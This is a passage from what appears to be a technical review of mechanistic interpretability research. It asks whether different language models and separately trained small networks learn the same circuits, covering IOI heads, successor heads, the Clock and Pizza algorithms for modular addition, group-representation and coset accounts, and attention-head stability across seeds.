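The corrupted prompts for activation patching swapped the two numbers in each question, which changes the right answer from yes to no. The position of each number's first digit mattered in every model, as expected, because that digit usually decides the answer. The table shows which heads restored most of the gap when patched at the last position, where the model answers.

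| Model | Highest-scoring head | Its score | Next-highest score | Answer visible before that layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 17 of 28, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 24 of 36, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 22 of 36, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 18 of 28, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 15 of 32, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes, from layer 13 |
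| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 25 of 42, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Partly, from layer 18 |

The last column comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the Qwen models, the "yes" and "no" questions form separate groups in the top head's output and in the residual stream after its layer, but not before it. One or two heads in the middle to late layers therefore seem to write the answer. Changing the activations along the main direction of such a head's output shifted the model's preference roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted, and often reversed it. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the answer is visible earlier, so their top heads probably pass on a result computed by other components.

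Path patching revealed more of the circuit in two of the Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds the two top heads in layer 24. One of these two mainly drives a neuron that favours "Yes", and the other a neuron that favours "No". Similarly, in Qwen3-1.7B, a head in layer 15 feeds two heads in layer 17. Bhardia and colleagues report the same structure in all four Qwen models, but their evidence is much weaker for the other two. The strongest connection they list has an effect of 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.15 and 0.40 in the first two.

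They also describe the computation in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 as spread over many heads. That fits Gemma, but Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as much as the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The earlier signal is better evidence of a difference, although principal component analysis can miss information that accounts for little of the variation. A classifier trained on each layer's activations would be more sensitive. The Llama and Gemma models are also the two largest, and both are instruction-tuned.

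Near-identical accuracy therefore did not imply the same mechanism, but the study doesn't establish what Llama 3 and Gemma 2 do instead. Bhardia and colleagues did not run path patching on those two models because there was no clear set of heads to start from.

Xu found a similar contrast on the greater-than task, in which the model must supply a plausible end year. Removing five heads chosen by their attention patterns lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo. Removing random heads from the same layers made almost no difference in any of the three models.

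### IOI in GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo

GPT-2 small and the Pythia models both use name movers and S-inhibition heads for IOI. Copy suppression heads pass the same behavioural test in both families but have opposite effects on the answer. In GPT-2 small, these heads hurt performance because they make the right name less likely. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia the heads help, because they make the wrong name less likely. Their explanation is that both names are already likely at that point, and the heads act on the one that has appeared more often.

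The two families also respond differently to changes in the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a separate circuit for each IOI sentence and then groups similar circuits. GPT-2 small's circuits form two groups, depending on which name comes first. Pythia-160M's form many smaller groups based on wording, such as whether the sentence begins with "While" or "Then". A comparison that uses only one sentence template could therefore overstate or understate how similar the two models are.

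Xu ran the same IOI ablations on OLMo, Pythia and OLMoE, and also removed previous-token and induction heads from all three. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the right name was the top prediction.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

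Each model depends most on a different type of head, even though OLMo and OLMoE have similar training data. But the top prediction is a coarse measure. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed it but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads matter in all three models. Previous-token heads serve many other purposes, so some of Pythia's 82-point drop could be general damage.

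GPT-2 small is missing from this comparison because Xu found that it scored the correct name above the wrong one on only 57% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues had measured 99.3% on their own prompts. Until someone explains that gap, it is hard to compare GPT-2 small with the three newer models.

### Grouped-query attention

The design of the attention layers may be one reason for such differences. Sohan Venkatesh's *Architecture, Not Scale* compares Pythia, which uses standard multi-head attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention.

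In multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head, which saves memory when the model generates text. If a layer has h query heads and n KV heads, each KV head serves

r = h / n query heads

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer, so seven query heads share each KV head. These seven can attend to different tokens because their queries differ, but they use the same keys and values.

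Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance on a task. A low count means the circuit is concentrated in a few heads. The tasks were IOI, induction on random tokens, and factual recall, with prompts such as "The capital of France is". For factual recall, one test used the facts each model knew, and another used only those all three models in the family knew, which tend to be easier.

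| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction test, so its induction entry means little. In the other rows, size has no consistent effect, but the families differ widely on induction and on most of the factual recall results. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is.

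### Does attention design explain the gap?

Part of the gap comes from what counts as one removal. In Qwen2.5, removing a "head" means removing a KV head, which disables all six or seven query heads that use it. The five most important IOI heads listed for Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 in layer 0, and all five share one KV head. Counted in query heads, the IOI result is more concentrated in Pythia, with two to five removed, than in Qwen2.5, with six or seven. For induction, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 removed in Pythia-6.9B. Only one query head in a Qwen2.5 group may matter, but this experiment can't show that. For factual recall, the gap is still wide when counted in query heads, except for Pythia-6.9B, where the count is 4.

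A second problem is that in the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, the most damaging KV head to remove is in layer 0, and within each model it is the same head for IOI and factual recall. Every later layer depends on what layer 0 writes, so removing part of it may damage the model generally without locating a circuit for either task. General damage would also make the results look the same for easy and hard facts, a similarity that Venkatesh interprets as a sign of a stable circuit.

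Venkatesh checked that removing a random head from the middle layers caused no damage. A better control would be to remove another KV head in layer 0 and also test on ordinary text, because removing random heads from an early layer can do damage too. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that removing random heads from the same early layer as the chosen ones lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 percentage points on a task that involves continuing series such as days and months.

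After the removal, Qwen2.5-1.5B's logit difference on IOI went from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model clearly favored the wrong name. This suggests something more specific than general damage, since random noise should leave the difference near zero. But a damaged model that simply repeated the more frequent name would also favor the wrong one.

Some of the measurements are also doubtful. Pythia-1.4B started with a logit difference of only 0.41 on IOI, so 80% damage is a change of about 0.33. Xu measured a difference of 4.00 for Pythia 1B, though on different sentences. Venkatesh reports an abrupt "phase transition" in factual recall between Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, but the paper gives eight removals for the smaller model in one passage and only one in another passage and in the results table. If one is correct, the count doesn't change with size, and the main difference is that the most important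 head moves from layer 4 to layer 0. The text attributes the damage at layer 0 (97.2% for the 1.5B model and 92.8% for the 7B) to one KV head, but the table's caption attributes it to the whole layer.

Even with perfect measurements, comparing two families could not isolate the effect of attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. The factual prompts differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B use grouped-query attention, as Qwen2.5 does, but Bhardia and colleagues found no dominant head in Gemma. Grouped-query attention therefore does not guarantee a concentrated circuit, at least on the task of comparing numbers.

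There is better evidence for a narrower effect in Llama-3.1, where heads that share keys and values often implement the same or similar relations. Elhelo and Geva (2024) found this in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, which uses the weights of six models to work out which relations each head implements, such as country to capital. The similarity fits the design, since these heads copy from the same values, but it doesn't show that the circuits are smaller.

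Researchers could settle whether attention design causes the difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 by training pairs of models that differ only in whether query heads share keys and values. Both models in a pair would have the same data, tokeniser, training recipe and number of query heads. The experiment would need several seeds and model sizes. Researchers should remove the same number of query heads from each model and compare the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. If the models with shared keys and values still had more concentrated circuits, attention design would be the cause. If the gap disappeared, the data or training recipe would be a more likely explanation.

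### Successor heads

Some mechanisms do recur across families. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, introduced successor heads, which raise the next item in a series, and tested every head in the same way:

1. Pass the token "Monday" through the model's embedding and first MLP block.
2. Multiply the result by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that token.
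3. Convert the output into logits and check whether "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day.
4. Repeat this for eight kinds of series, including numbers, months and letters.

A head qualifies if it passes the test for more than half of the tokens. The test needs no prompts, so differences in how models respond to wording can't affect the result.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but no head in GPT-2 Large met the threshold. On Roman numerals, which they had left out of the initial test, the Pythia heads did well but the original Llama-7B did poorly.

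Successor heads also seem to use similar information in different families. In Pythia-1.4B, an SAE trained on the output of the first MLP block found features for the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 appears in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second" and "February". The same pattern appeared in Pythia-2.8B and in a separately trained copy of GPT-2 medium. Replacing the feature for 5 with the one for 7 in the representation of "fifth" made Pythia-1.4B's successor head favour "eighth". Such replacements did not work for days or letters, so these features are only part of the explanation.

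Gould and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B on 64 numbered lists from real text. In all of them, the successor head contributed more than any other head to predicting the correct next label. The same head also helps complete acronyms, which seems to be an unrelated task.

Later work supports parts of this account. Tigges and colleagues wrote their own version of the successor score to use on Pythia because the original code was not public, so their results are a partly independent check. Elhelo and Geva tested a related relation, from one year to the next. In one of their models, removing the heads that implement it reduced accuracy on that task from 92% to zero, but accuracy on other tasks fell only from 83% to 79%. Removing random heads instead left accuracy on the year task at 87%.

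It is less clear that every family depends on successor heads. Xu removed five heads that attend to their own position, as a successor head might, and tested the models on series of days, months and numbers. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 81 in OLMo and 2 in OLMoE. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of 21, 57.5 and 21 points, with wide variation, so it is unclear whether any of the three drops was specific to the chosen heads. Xu also chose the heads by their attention, and so may have missed the real successor heads. A fairer test would use Gould and colleagues' score to choose heads in each family, then remove them and test the models on the same series.

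## Do small networks trained separately on one task learn the same algorithm?

Model families differ in data, tokeniser and design, which makes it hard to say why their circuits differ. Very small networks trained on one mathematical task are easier to compare, because researchers can repeat the training hundreds of times and change only the random seed. They can also check each network on every possible input and often work out its entire algorithm from the weights.

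### Modular addition

The most studied task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 11, for example, 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers learn to do this. The network places each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It then scores each possible answer c by

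score of c = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. When c = 2, a + b − c is 11, so the angle is k full turns and the cosine is 1. No other answer gives a whole number of turns, so 2 gets the highest score for any frequency from 1 to 10. The table shows the scores for two frequencies and their sum.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
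|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | −0.96 | −0.14 | 1.00 | −0.14 | −0.96 | 0.42 | 0.84 | −0.65 | −0.65 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| k = 5 | 0.84 | −0.96 | 1.00 | −0.96 | 0.84 | −0.65 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | −0.12 | −1.10 | 2.00 | −1.10 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 1.26 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 1.26 | −0.24 |

Suppose two training runs produce networks that use different frequencies, k = 3 in one and k = 5 in the other. Both networks use the same algorithm, but their weights would not match because they follow waves of different frequencies. Their highest-scoring wrong answers also differ (6 and 9 for k = 3, 0 and 4 for k = 5). Trained networks usually combine several frequencies. In this example, combining the two frequencies increases the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.16 to 0.74.

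The random starting weights largely determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with a weak mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that is strongest at the start, and whose input and output waves are most closely aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates.

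### Clock and Pizza

Networks that use the same circles can still combine the two numbers in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) describes two algorithms that both place a number a at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p.

The Clock algorithm is the one that Nanda and colleagues found. It adds the angles with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

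This requires multiplying a value from a by a value from b, which attention layers can do. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line. Finding it requires absolute values rather than multiplication, and ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, can compute absolute values easily.

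The two algorithms give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on a − b. The next table gives the score of the right answer for three sums that all equal 2 when p = 11.

| Sum | Clock, any k | Pizza, k = 3 | Pizza, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
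| 4 + 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

On the k = 3 circle, 0 and 2 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. The scores of all eleven answers shrink together, and a little noise could put a wrong answer ahead. The k = 5 circle doesn't have this problem with 0 and 2, which is another reason to use several frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues based two tests on these differences. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings. It should be close to 1 for Pizza, which treats the two numbers alike. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. It should be low for Pizza, because a − b explains much of the variation. Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers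 with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally.

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The researchers then kept only one circle in each network's embeddings. The accuracy of the fixed-attention network fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on a − b.

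Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to find out what shifts a network from one algorithm to the other. Networks learned Pizza when attention was mostly fixed and Clock when it was mostly ordinary, with a fairly sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched to Clock. The paper suggests this is because extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention. Some networks may also use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

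These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of those networks to future work.

### Group composition

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to take two group elements, a and b, and output ab, the single element equivalent to the two combined.

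They concluded that the networks use what mathematicians call representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

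If c is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the score in the earlier formula. Each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation, meaning one that can't be split into smaller ones.

In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. One, called sign, records only whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps. The other, called standard, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the remaining 15% did not make the predictions worse. The researchers found the same kind of solution in MLPs and transformers for seven groups.

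Which representations a network learned depended on the random seed. Across 50 runs on S5, most networks learned two, typically sign and standard, but some learned different ones or more than two. Chughtai and colleagues therefore count their results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Networks tended to learn representations with smaller matrices, as the researchers had expected, but only loosely. They learned the standard representation much more often than another that also uses 4 × 4 matrices.

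### The coset dispute

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S5 experiment with the same network design but concluded instead that the networks sort permutations into cosets. The permutations that leave one object in place form a smaller group inside S5, and combining each of them with one other permutation gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

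Suppose the network has to check whether the combined permutation belongs to this coset. The first permutation moves object 1 to some place i, and the second moves the object in some place j to place 5, so the combination moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when i = j. One neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places i, assigns the same values with opposite signs to the five possible places j, and adds the two values. The total is zero only if i = j. A ReLU neuron is active only when its total is positive, so a second neuron with all the signs reversed covers the negative totals. When either neuron is active, the network can rule out the 24 permutations in the coset. There are 25 such checks, one for each pairing of an object with a place, and together they identify the answer.

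Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. When they removed the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern, 126 networks kept the same accuracy and the other two scored at least 98%. They predicted that reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution would prevent the totals from cancelling, and accuracy did fall to zero. When they reversed both signs, accuracy stayed at 100%. They also predicted that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value would help, since a single neuron would then respond to both positive and negative totals, and the networks' loss did fall.

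They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are 1 and −1. They also offered another explanation for the scores Chughtai and colleagues had measured. The number of cosets that contain both the right answer and a candidate answer correlates with the trace, so the scores fit both explanations.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that each account correctly describes individual neurons but omits how they work together. A representation's matrices can permute a small set of vectors among themselves, much as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron permutes its corners. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's weights encode where the matrices send one of these vectors, measured along a fixed direction. Many permutations send a vector to the same place, so the neuron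 responds to them identically, which produces the coset pattern. They also proved that any input weights that fit both earlier descriptions must have this form.

This explains the preference that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other representation with 4 × 4 matrices. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

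To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, without running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations. A program based on a good explanation should be fast and give a high guarantee. The program for their own explanation was about three times as fast as running every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. Their program for the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. That doesn't refute the account, because the program may have made overly pessimistic assumptions about details the account doesn't specify.

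The new explanation also gave no guarantee for roughly half the networks. Many of these really were different: some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and others did not use the same direction throughout the circuit. The second group also had higher loss and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a worse solution. All 100 networks fitted both of the older, looser descriptions, but only about half fitted the more exact one.

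Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and got qualitatively similar results. An explanation can therefore pass several intervention tests and still be wrong about how the network works.

### One abstract algorithm for modular addition?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only 10 is in both cosets.

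A prime such as 11 can't be split up in this way, so McCracken and colleagues use "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. In the table of scores for 4 + 9, the answers with positive scores are 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 for k = 3, and 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9 for k = 5. For k = 1 they would be 0 to 4. Only 2, the right answer, is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues proved that random frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others if the number of frequencies is proportional to log p.

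They tested this on MLPs and on transformers with fixed and ordinary attention, each with up to four layers:

- In every design, a simple wave in a plus a wave in b closely matched most neurons in the first layer. Replacing the neurons with these waves preserved accuracy in most training settings.
- The number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to log p.
- When p was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks favoured the frequencies that correspond to them.

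The fit was looser in the later layers of transformers, where some neurons depend directly on a + b. Another exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learned every possible frequency, about p/2 of them. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer greatly reduced the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on other groups, but so far the evidence comes from modular addition and from Stander and colleagues' permutation networks.

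Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock algorithm does not arise in practice. They trained hundreds of networks with p = 59, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and plotted each group's inputs for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. With either kind of attention, the points usually formed the filled disc that Pizza's midpoints would produce. The points from the Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues also formed this disc. For an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, the points instead formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which can be flattened into the disc.

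There is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer share a first-layer layout, but weaker evidence that they carry out the whole computation identically. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared which inputs activated neurons most strongly, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are the same. It was 0.03 between the two transformers and at least 0.17 between either of them and the MLP that formed a torus. On Zhong and colleagues' gradient test, the distance between the transformers was 0.77. That is a large gap for designs that are supposed to work in the same way, although some individual networks of the two kinds had similar scores.

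### Does the answer depend on the level of description?

Whether two networks that combine the same frequencies differently have "the same algorithm" is partly a choice, unlike the factual question of whether networks with ordinary attention form a disc. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Researchers who say that two models share an algorithm therefore have to specify how detailed an algorithm they mean.

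The approximate-coset description is more informative than one vague enough to fit every network that gives the right answers, because it would be wrong if neurons did not follow simple waves. But it can't explain why, when all but one circle is removed, one network fails at particular values of a − b while another is unaffected by a − b. The distinction between Clock and Pizza explains this, so it remains useful even if both belong to one broader family.

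Two networks can also look unrelated only because a researcher has described one of them in unsuitable mathematical terms. Earlier researchers found no clear pattern in the frequencies of transformers trained on modular multiplication. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, rewrote each number as a power of one fixed number, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 11, for example, 5 is 2⁴ and 8 is 2³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 2⁷, which equals 7. In these terms, the network's solution is a version of the Clock.

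Networks can also share a fairly detailed algorithm but use different numbers of neurons to carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition with different learning rules, which determine how errors change the weights. Every rule that led to a general solution produced the same wave-based algorithm. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer used the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons. When the learning signals were made equally strong for every neuron, the layer used about 254, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. These neuron counts varied little between seeds. Networks that used more neurons were less affected by the deletion of random neurons. Those that used fewer later learned subtraction about twice as fast, mainly by using neurons that had been almost inactive during addition.

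## Do separate training runs of one language model produce the same attention heads?

Language models take much more compute to train than small arithmetic networks, and nobody can read a whole algorithm from a language model's weights. Researchers have therefore mostly compared individual parts across training runs, especially attention heads. Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models from scratch for one such comparison.

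These models came in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of them covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP blocks or none, and two optimisers (the rules that update the weights during training). Each of these had 50 runs. The other two were 12-layer models with the design of GPT-2 small, one for each optimiser, with five runs each. Within a configuration, the runs differed only in their random seed. The smaller models were trained on only 2 billion tokens and the 12-layer ones on 9 billion, compared with 300 billion for Pythia.

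### The stability score

To match heads across runs by their attention patterns, Bali and colleagues pick one run as the anchor and score each of its heads in four steps:

1. Give the anchor and another run the same prompt. Write out each head's attention weights as one long list, and calculate the cosine similarity between the anchor head's list and that of a head in the same layer of the other run.
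2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do this for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with all the other runs, and average the results.

With N runs, the stability of head h is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ maxⱼ [average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_j)]

where n runs over the other runs, j over the heads in the same layer of run n, and A is a head's attention pattern.

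Suppose the anchor head always attends to the previous token, and two other runs each have two heads in the same layer. One prompt has three tokens and the other has five. The first token of each prompt can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same attention pattern for that token.

| Candidate | Attends to | Three tokens | Five tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2, head 1 | Previous token (90%) and itself (10%) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
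| Run 2, head 2 | First token | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run 3, head 1 | Previous token (50%) and itself (50%) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Run 3, head 2 | Itself | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The best matches score 0.99 and 0.80, so the anchor head's stability is about 0.90.

### Stability by layer

In the 8-layer model with MLP blocks and 8 heads per layer, average stability was close to 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the output. Two heads that score 0.70 can still differ greatly. On a 50-token prompt, for example, a perfect previous-token head would score 0.71 against a head that splits its attention equally between the previous token and its own position. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was usually near the middle.

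Bali and colleagues also let each head match a head in any layer of the other run. Scores rose slightly, but the middle layers were still the least stable. The best match for most heads was at the same depth, though matches for middle-layer heads were more often in neighbouring layers.

The high scores in early layers may partly reflect similarity among the heads there. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model and found that those in early and late layers closely resembled others in their layer, while middle-layer heads were more distinctive. If all the heads in a layer attend in much the same way, any of them will have a good match in another run. A fairer score would subtract each head's similarity to the others in its own layer.

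Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop comes from how the score is calculated. In the example above, the head that attends to the first token scores 0.67 on three tokens and 0.40 on five, and would score 0.04 on fifty, although neither head has changed what it does. Stability scores from prompts of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

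### The effect of weight decay

Layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. In the configurations with at least four layers, the correlation was always negative but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Limiting the growth of the weights might therefore make heads more stable, so half of the configurations used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

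Compared with Adam, AdamW clearly increased stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, but made little difference in 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. Prediction quality barely changed. The evidence is best for the models with up to 8 layers, because both optimizers used the same learning rate. In the 12-layer models, the learning rate was twice as high with AdamW as with Adam, so either the optimizer or the learning rate could have caused the improvement.

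If two laboratories train the same design to the same accuracy, how similar their models' attention heads are could therefore depend on a setting that a circuit paper might not mention.

### The residual stream and the importance of unstable heads

Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream was consistently more stable across runs than the heads that write to it. This would help explain how models with different heads can make similar predictions. However, they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and a CKA of 0.9 does not necessarily indicate closer agreement than a cosine similarity of 0.8.

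They also tested whether the unstable heads matter by setting each head's output to zero in one run and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. In later layers, removing the less stable heads tended to harm predictions more. The paper's abstract presents this as a main finding, but the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. With only eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The trend justifies a larger test, but it is not yet good evidence that the most important heads are the hardest to reproduce.

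Some heads may differ between runs because they do almost nothing. In a small two-layer transformer, McCann found two heads whose removal had almost no effect, although their weights were about as large as those of working heads. The weights of such heads vary from seed to seed because training does not push them towards any particular values. A low average stability could therefore come partly from unused heads.

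### What an attention pattern leaves out

The biggest limitation of the stability score is that it doesn't measure what a head writes. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, for example, name movers and negative name movers attend to names in the same way but have opposite effects on the answer. If one run had a name mover and another had a negative name mover in the same layer, the two heads could score as a good match.

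It can also match heads that are inactive. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons that control how much a head attends to the first token. A head that attends mostly to that token produces very little output, so it is effectively inactive. Two heads with unrelated functions would look alike on any prompt where both are inactive. Bali and colleagues used varied general prompts written by ChatGPT, and a head that specialises in something rare might be active on only a few of them.

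The score also doesn't reflect differences in how many heads perform the same function. If the anchor has three previous-token heads and another run has only one, all three of the anchor's heads can match that one head and score well.

Runs of the same design share a tokeniser, so researchers could also compare which tokens each head makes more or less likely. Ablating the matched heads in each run would then show whether both models use them for the same task.

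### Previous-token heads in Pythia

Most researchers can't train their own copies of a language model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs to the original one for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each of the ten runs per size has 154 checkpoints. The new runs have different starting weights and a different data order. At 160 million parameters, three more runs change only the data order and another three change only the starting weights, so researchers can study the effect of each separately.

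Training was mostly consistent, but two of the ten 410M runs (seeds 3 and 4) had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A study of heads at this size should report those two runs separately. Even normal runs of the same size, which had similar accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, agreed only moderately on individual answers. Their agreement score was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

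Trott used the nine new runs at four of these sizes to try out the proposed axes of correspondence between models. In practice, each axis leads to a different kind of claim:

| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every run has heads that do a certain job |
| Position | These heads are halfway through the network |
| Development | They form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | They are in the layer after the heads that feed them |
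| Configuration | Their weights lie in the same region of weight space |

The test case was previous-token heads. Trott gave each model ten English stories and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the preceding token:

score = 1/(n − 1) · Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i = 2 to n

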